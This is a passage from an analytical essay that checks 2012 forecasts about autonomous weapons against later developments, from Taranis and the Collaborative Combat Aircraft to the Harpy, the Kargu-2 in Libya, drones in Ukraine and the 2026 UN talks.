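In its February 2016 budget request, the Navy turned the project into a tanker. Its Super Hornet fighters were then flying between a fifth and a third of their sorties to refuel other aircraft, which wore them out and left fewer for combat. Refuelling was also a fairly undemanding first job for an unmanned aircraft on a crowded carrier deck. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, September 2016) still described the MQ-25 as a refuelling drone with strike capabilities. The aircraft now in production is a tanker, and Forces News' *MQ-25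 Stingray* lists surveillance and reconnaissance as a further role.

The MQ-25A's progress has been slow. The Navy chose Boeing to build it in 2018, and a prototype refuelled a Super Hornet in 2021. Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) puts the first production contract, awarded in September 2026, at $562 million. The contract covers three aircraft and early parts for three more, with deliveries from 2029. The Navy plans a fleet of 76, including nine for development and testing. In October the carrier USS *Ronald Reagan*, at sea, took control of an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). In November, more than thirteen years after the X-47B's landings, Boeing and the Navy were still preparing to send the MQ-25A to a carrier for the first time, according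 to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*.

### Taranis and the British promise

Taranis was a stealthy, jet-powered demonstrator about the size of a Hawk training aircraft. BAE Systems led the project with the Ministry of Defence and other companies, and unveiled the aircraft in July 2010. Its designers called it autonomous and hoped it would lead to an aircraft that could precisely hit distant targets, even on another continent. Like the X-47B, it was unarmed but had two weapons bays.

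Britain's Ministry of Defence promised that any aircraft like Taranis entering service would "at all times" be under the control of trained military crews on the ground. Asked whether Taranis would choose its own targets, Air Chief Marshal Simon Bryant of the Royal Air Force replied only that this was "a very sensitive area" to which the service was paying a lot of attention. Human Rights Watch took this to mean that greater autonomy remained possible. One guarded answer is weak evidence that the service intended it, though Bryant could simply have said no if a settled policy had ruled it out.

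The ministry's promise was also weaker than it seemed, because "control" could mean that a person had to order each attack or only that a person supervised the aircraft and could override it. British terminology added to the ambiguity. A 2011 doctrine note reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, so an aircraft could find and attack targets by itself and still be classed as automated.

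Taranis first flew on 10 August 2013, about two years later than planned, at the Woomera test range in South Australia. A test pilot commanded the flight from the ground, and it lasted about 15 minutes. BAE and the ministry did not announce it until February 2014, after the aircraft had flown again in a stealthier configuration. A third round of trials followed in 2015. By then the project had cost the government and its industrial partners about £185 million.

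BAE had described in advance how a simulated attack would work. Taranis would follow a pre-programmed corridor to a search area and look for a target. When it identified one, mission command would verify it. Taranis would carry out a simulated firing only if mission command authorized it, and would then fly home along a programmed route. The results remain largely secret.

This came closer to the predicted full autonomy than anything the X-47B did. A machine that searches an area and proposes a target has taken over part of target selection, even if a human must approve the attack. Such approval means little unless the person knows enough to question the machine's proposal, as Bode and Watts argued about air defence systems. BAE's outline did not specify how much information an operational version would give its commander.

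### The end of the Anglo-French aircraft

Taranis was meant to contribute to a larger British-French project. The two countries had agreed in 2010 to work together on combat drones, and in 2014 they committed £120 million to a feasibility study that drew on Taranis and its French-led counterpart, nEUROn. In March 2016 they announced plans to spend more than £1.5 billion on demonstrators, with work to begin in 2017.

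That stage never began. In July 2017 France agreed to develop a crewed fighter with Germany, and a year later Britain launched its own crewed design, Tempest, which became a joint project with Italy and Japan in 2022. Cost, Brexit and both countries' wish for a new fighter probably contributed. Neither government cited concern about autonomy as a reason.

Britain then looked for smaller drones to accompany its fighters. In 2021 it ordered a demonstrator called Mosquito. It cancelled the project in June 2022, before the aircraft had flown, after the air force concluded that smaller, cheaper drones would be a better investment. In 2025 the air force introduced StormShroud, a small, unarmed drone that jams enemy radar. France, by contrast, announced in 2024 that it would develop a combat drone based on nEUROn to fly alongside its Rafale fighters in the 2030s.

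### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force revived the armed autonomous jet on a larger scale with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned aircraft that accompany crewed fighters and can carry missiles. The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, which followed that October. Anduril said that the Fury flew semi-autonomously from the start, with nobody steering it remotely. The operator's role in flight is therefore much the same as with the X-47B, which operators directed with mouse clicks.

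The Fury and Vengeance, both collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), differ from the X-47B in their weapons and numbers. *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that both models fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in 2026, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November. The Air Force had given both companies production contracts in June, aiming to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026). The Pentagon requested about $1.15 billion to buy CCAs in the 2027 budget year alone, nearly as much as the whole X-47B demonstration had cost. Both models were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, and the Air Force said it would release only limited details about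 it.

Both aircraft fired missiles at a digital target, which existed only as data. The shots showed that a CCA can carry and launch a missile, but they did not test whether its own sensors could find a hostile aircraft and tell it from a friendly or civilian one. DefenseScoop reported the shots but not who had authorised them.

Air Force officials have said a human will authorise any use of weapons by a CCA. This commitment is stricter than the Pentagon's general directive, whose 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but allows a weapon to select targets itself. A later government can change this policy, and not everyone in charge of the programme thought the technology required it. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in an F-16 controlled by AI software and afterwards told the Associated Press he would trust such software to decide whether to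 launch weapons.

Air combat will make the policy harder to follow. A fighter pilot who directs several CCAs must also fly and survive, so each added drone leaves less time for each decision. An enemy will also try to jam the link through which the pilot gives permission, as Anderson and Waxman foresaw in their 2012 scenario. An aircraft that loses the link can hold fire, which is a military disadvantage, or act on earlier instructions. However, aerial targets are easier to identify than people on the ground, because the sky contains fewer objects and many of them can be identified by radar or radio signals. A CCA that chose its own targets in the air would still be very different from the weapon that most worried Human Rights Watch.

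*U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force bought the aircraft and their mission autonomy software under separate contracts. This makes it easier to replace the software without replacing the fleet, but outsiders may be unable to tell from the aircraft how much its operators still decide.

### Did the trend stop or move?

The cancelled programmes count against a simple version of the trend argument, in which each prototype is a step toward an autonomous weapon in service. The Navy spent more than a decade on carrier strike drones, then ordered a tanker. Britain tested a stealthy attack drone and went back to a crewed fighter. Such outcomes are common. Holland Michel, Gettinger and their students looked up 30 unmanned systems that Peter Singer had presented in 2009 as early signs of a robotics revolution. By 2016, 14 were cancelled or inactive,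 13 were active or deployed, and three were still in development.

But Holland Michel and Gettinger also warned that a military programme's technology can outlast the programme, and gave the X-47 line as an example of one project leading to another. Later events partly support this. The MQ-25 comes from the same Navy unmanned carrier aviation office that ran the 2015 refuelling test. The Navy may also return to armed drones. Williams (2026), in *Navy will likely fly CCAs sooner than F/A-XX, White House nom says*, reported that the service would probably operate its own CCAs before its next crewed fighter.

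The X-47B was a precursor to the CCAs only in a loose sense. Northrop Grumman, which built it, withdrew from the tanker competition in 2017 and designed neither of the first two CCAs. The Air Force's work on autonomy for them came largely from its own research projects. The X-47B and the CCAs are connected more by continued demand for armed autonomous aircraft than by a shared line of development. The cancellations fit this view, because governments dropped the earlier aircraft mainly over cost and competing priorities. The decisions are therefore not evidence of restraint about letting machines choose targets. A cheaper aircraft weakens the case for cancellation, and the Air Force set out to buy CCAs for roughly a third of the price of an F-35 or less.

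The evidence on the human role has changed much less. In 2012 officials promised that people would control any attack by these aircraft, and American officials were still promising this in 2026. In 2012, however, an air force that wanted to remove people from the decision to attack would first have had to develop an armed aircraft from an unarmed prototype. The US Air Force now has such an armed aircraft in production, so the remaining obstacles are the reliability of its sensors and software, and the policy of human control.

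## Where machines did begin to select targets

One weapon on the 2012 list, the Harpy, already found its own targets. It is an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s that destroys air defence radars. Its crew launches it from the ground toward an area where they expect radars to be, and it can circle there for up to nine hours while its sensor searches for their signals. When it detects a signal that meets its programmed criteria, it dives into the radar and explodes. The long flight is useful because air defence crews often switch their radars off to hide their position.

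### Whether the Harpy was already fully autonomous

In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, a two-part article of July 2014, Paul Scharre argued that the Harpy selects its own targets. Scharre had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and was by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He compared the Harpy with a homing missile. A pilot who fires a homing missile at distant aircraft may know them only as radar data and may be unable to call the missile back. But the pilot has decided to attack those aircraft, and fires so that nothing else is in the missile's view when it begins to search. The Harpy's crew does not know which radars it will hit. The two weapons' sensors may work in much the same way, but the Harpy flies for longer and searches a wider area, and the person launching it has decided less about what it will attack.

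The Harpy could be called something less for two reasons. First, it follows a simple rule, and Scharre accepted that anyone who reserves "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves would class it as merely automated. Second, people choose a good deal in advance. In a passage from Scharre's later book, quoted in CNAS (2018), the person launching the Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and time, and the Harpy picks the radar. The stored description of a type of target, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls a "target profile", is narrow for a radar, and a mistaken match is unlikely to be a person. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, made this point by saying that a child walking down the street does not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, in a 2021 article from *The Verge* that Rešlová reprinted in *Libya, The Use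 of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

If Scharre is right, Human Rights Watch was wrong to write in 2012, and to repeat in May 2014, that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. The Harpy would then be an early example of the forecast weapons, and the forecast could only be about such weapons becoming common or being used against people. If the Harpy is merely automated, the statement stands, but that classification is hard to support with the definitions in *Losing Humanity*, which depend on the human role, because the report described no human step after the Harpy's launch. Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines gives it little support either, since the Harpy flies over open country and responds to whatever it detects. Even with limits on area and target type, the machine selects the particular radar.

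Scharre's reading therefore fits the 2012 definition better. It also fits the wording in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which describes autonomous weapons systems as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs".

The existence of an autonomous weapon in the 1980s also complicates the argument that weapons are trending toward full autonomy. Scharre asked why armed forces had built so few others when the technology was decades old. Besides the Harpy, the only one he found in service was the PMK-2, a Russian and Chinese sea mine that releases a torpedo at a passing ship. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that searched for Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but withdrew it in the 1990s. Officers told him that crews did not know where to fire it unless they had good information about where the ships were, in which case they would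 have wanted an ordinary homing missile. LOCAAS, an American munition of the 1990s, never entered service, and its later version put a person in the loop, as did the Harpy's successor, the Harop. Scharre doubted that there was any clear trend toward machines selecting targets, because commanders have good reasons to want a communications link to their weapons. He expected the hard choice about autonomy to come when an enemy jammed that link.

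### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives on its target. Its maker, STM, advertises software that recognises vehicles and people, which makes it very different from a weapon that hunts radars. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier. It reported that armed drones or loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

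Many news outlets took this to mean that a robot might have hunted people by itself for the first time, but the text supports less than that. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon carried out any given attack, and a drone programmed to work without a link may still have had one when it attacked. *The Verge* read a later sentence about "significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's forces, but grammatically it refers to their Pantsir air defence systems. The panel did not identify any specific autonomous attack by date, place and victim. It listed confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published analyses, its own continuing analysis and social media as the sources for its whole account of how the fighting changed. Its annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic.

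Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported a denial by the manufacturer, STM. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quoted İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, who said that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cited anonymous sources who said that the drones flew to the area by themselves and that operators then decided whether to strike. The panel's report implies instead that people chose the area and perhaps the type of target, and that the drone selected which vehicle or fighter to hit.

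Nobody outside the operation can easily tell whether a drone selected its own target. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that a drone acting by itself looks just like one that is not. Kallenborn thought that the panel had "heavily" implied the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, so it was hard to say what had caused any casualties. There is fairly good evidence that a drone with the relevant capability was in Libya, but poor evidence that it selected a target there. In late 2024, Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* still called the attack only the first "potential" use of a modern fully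 autonomous weapon.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence, but mostly for a smaller step. Both sides use small attack drones that an operator flies by live video, and both sides jam the radio link. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish an attack that a person has begun:

1. The operator flies toward the target area and looks for something to attack.
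2. The operator marks a particular object on the screen, such as one tank. This is the lock-on.
3. Software follows that object from one video frame to the next.
4. As the drone descends, the terrain or a jammer cuts the link, and the operator loses both the picture and the ability to call off the attack.
5. The software steers the drone into the marked object.

The person selects the target and the machine controls the last part of the flight. In Scharre's terms, this is a homing munition. However, the software must keep identifying the marked object in the picture. If it mistakes a nearby tractor for the marked tank, it will hit something nobody chose, although it was not designed to do so.

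In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that such autonomy had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If each drone has the same independent chance of success, the average number needed for one hit falls from 5–10 to less than 1.5. Her figures rely heavily on Ukrainians who build or use the systems, so the exact gain is uncertain, but even half that gain would be a clear incentive to use such autonomy.

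Anderson and Waxman imagined this situation in 2012, in which jamming pushes people out of the decision. So far, the main response in Ukraine has been to have a person choose the target earlier, before the link fails, rather than have the machine find one itself.

### Drones reported to search for targets

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. The company had an obvious interest in advertising this capability, and CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), also by Scharre, cautions that nobody had independently verified the claim. But the paper also says that only a small technical step separated the technology then available from a drone that searches for its own targets. If Saker's account is accurate, people chose where to send the Scout and what kinds of object it should recognise, and the drone chose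 which object to attack.

Heller (2023), an article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, includes among its examples Ukraine's Punisher, which can attack without human intervention when it works with a smaller reconnaissance drone. This does not necessarily mean that the Punisher selects its own targets, because a person may choose them from the reconnaissance pictures.

A stronger case appeared in June 2025, when Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of a Russian attack drone called the V2U. The agency said the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, and that Russia was using it mainly in the Sumy region. This is better evidence than marketing material because the agency had examined the drone's components, including a small computer capable of running image recognition. But the agency belongs to one side in the war, and the components can't establish whether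 the drone or a person chose the target on a particular flight.

By November 2026 the news agency AFP had reported, in a story carried by Gulf News as *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), that analysts had noted the use of lethal autonomous weapons by Russia in Ukraine and by the United States in its attacks on Iran, although the weapons were not yet in widespread use. The claim about Iran is weaker because it includes no named weapon or attack. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had been blunter in June, telling the Human Rights Council that "this reality is now upon us," according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. But his examples were drone attacks in general, including strikes that had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May, and most attack drones still have a pilot. In August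 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee said only that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously.

Together, these reports make it likely that drones in Ukraine have sometimes selected their own targets. They do not show how often this happened or what the error rate was. The error rate matters more than it did for the Harpy, because a drone that recognises shapes in video can mistake a civilian for a soldier.

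Machines also help to select targets without firing anything. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that armed forces were increasingly using AI to generate targets, citing the war against Iran, in which American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day. A person may approve every target, but at that rate the approval can become as cursory as the C-RAM operator's half-second veto. The weapon that strikes may be entirely conventional. The 2012 list included no target-generating software.

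### Swarms

The swarms now in combat are much smaller than those Human Rights Watch feared in 2012. Its list that year included SWARMS, an American technology through which it feared one person would supervise dozens of aircraft. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than 100 times, usually with three drones and at most eight. In a typical attack, soldiers assign a target area, one drone scouts the route, and two others work out between them when each will drop its bombs. A crew of three does work that would otherwise take nine people.

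The software therefore divides up an attack that people have ordered. This goes beyond the formation flying of 2012 because the software now times each bomb, but the people still outnumber or roughly match the drones. STM claims that up to 20 Kargu-2s can work together. The Nation (2024) describes American strategists' hopes for self-directed swarms of scores or hundreds of craft that change tactics collectively. Those are plans, much like the ones in the papers that Human Rights Watch cited in 2012.

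### What the counts show

The best-known attempt to count weapons that select their own targets came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2017. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen searched public sources for military systems with some autonomous function, such as navigation or target recognition, and compiled a dataset of 381, including some that were unarmed and some still in development. At least 49 of the weapons in service, about one in eight of the whole dataset, could detect and attack targets without human intervention. Air defences made up much of this group, and at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems of some kind.

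SIPRI's count of 49 shows that machine selection was already widespread in 2017, if one includes guns and missiles that shoot down other missiles. It does not show a trend, because SIPRI counted at only one date. That would take a second count by the same rules. The second count would also have to account for weapons that armed forces had given up, like the American anti-ship missile of the 1980s, because otherwise the total could only grow.

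In 2023, Bode and Watts, whose work on air defences is discussed above, published a survey that catalogued 24 loitering munitions and examined the fighting in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Loitering munitions began as weapons against radars, but armed forces were now using them against a wider range of targets, including people. Makers often advertised functions that might allow a weapon to select targets, but insisted that an operator remained in charge. The survey shows a change in what the weapons attack, but it could not measure the trend toward full autonomy that *Losing Humanity* predicted, because public sources rarely reveal whether an operator approved a given strike.

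### The dated forecasts

*Losing Humanity* also cited several forecasts with dates attached, and some of those dates have now passed.

| Forecast | Date implied | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years | 2032–2042 | Not yet due. Already true in 2012 if the Harpy counts |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011: artificial intelligence, as distinct from clever automation, in 5 to 15 years | 2016–2026 | Due. Broadly right about AI in general, unproven for weapons |
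| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011: fully autonomous swarms by 2025 | 2025 | Due. Small cooperating groups are in use, but no confirmed swarm selects targets unaided |
| US Air Force: humans "the weakest component" in many systems by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |

The British forecast about artificial intelligence was vague but has held up well. General-purpose AI models arrived within the forecast period, but that does not make them fit to control weapons. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that the most advanced systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Air Force's forecast is harder to judge because it concerned a wide array of systems and processes, not weapons in particular. In Ukraine, the weakest component has often been the radio link between the person and the machine.

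### Policy since 2012

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has never banned autonomous weapons. The 2012 version exempted some uses from special approval, chiefly the supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles against fast attacks. Senior officials had to approve most other autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The January 2023 revision kept the senior review and the flexible standard of human judgement, and AFP was still reporting that standard as American policy in November 2026. A weapon like the Harpy can meet the standard if officials are satisfied with the judgement people exercised before launch.

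Britain's promise has become looser since Taranis. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, but setting the system's limits in advance can count as involvement. France, which was not on the 2012 list, bans fully autonomous weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's control, which varies with the circumstances. Germany has said it rejects weapons entirely beyond human control. Israel has resisted a new treaty and argued that the existing laws of war are enough. None of these positions rules out letting a machine pick the individual target.

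Governments tried to agree on common limits at a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, but decisions required consensus among the 128 parties to the convention on conventional weapons. Some objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and the final text instead provides for two years of work to "elaborate" an international instrument, with no commitment to binding rules. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing because "the technology is racing ahead". Activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few instances in conflict zones but were not yet in widespread use, according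 to an Associated Press report that day, carried by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, which makes their statement that use is not widespread somewhat more credible.
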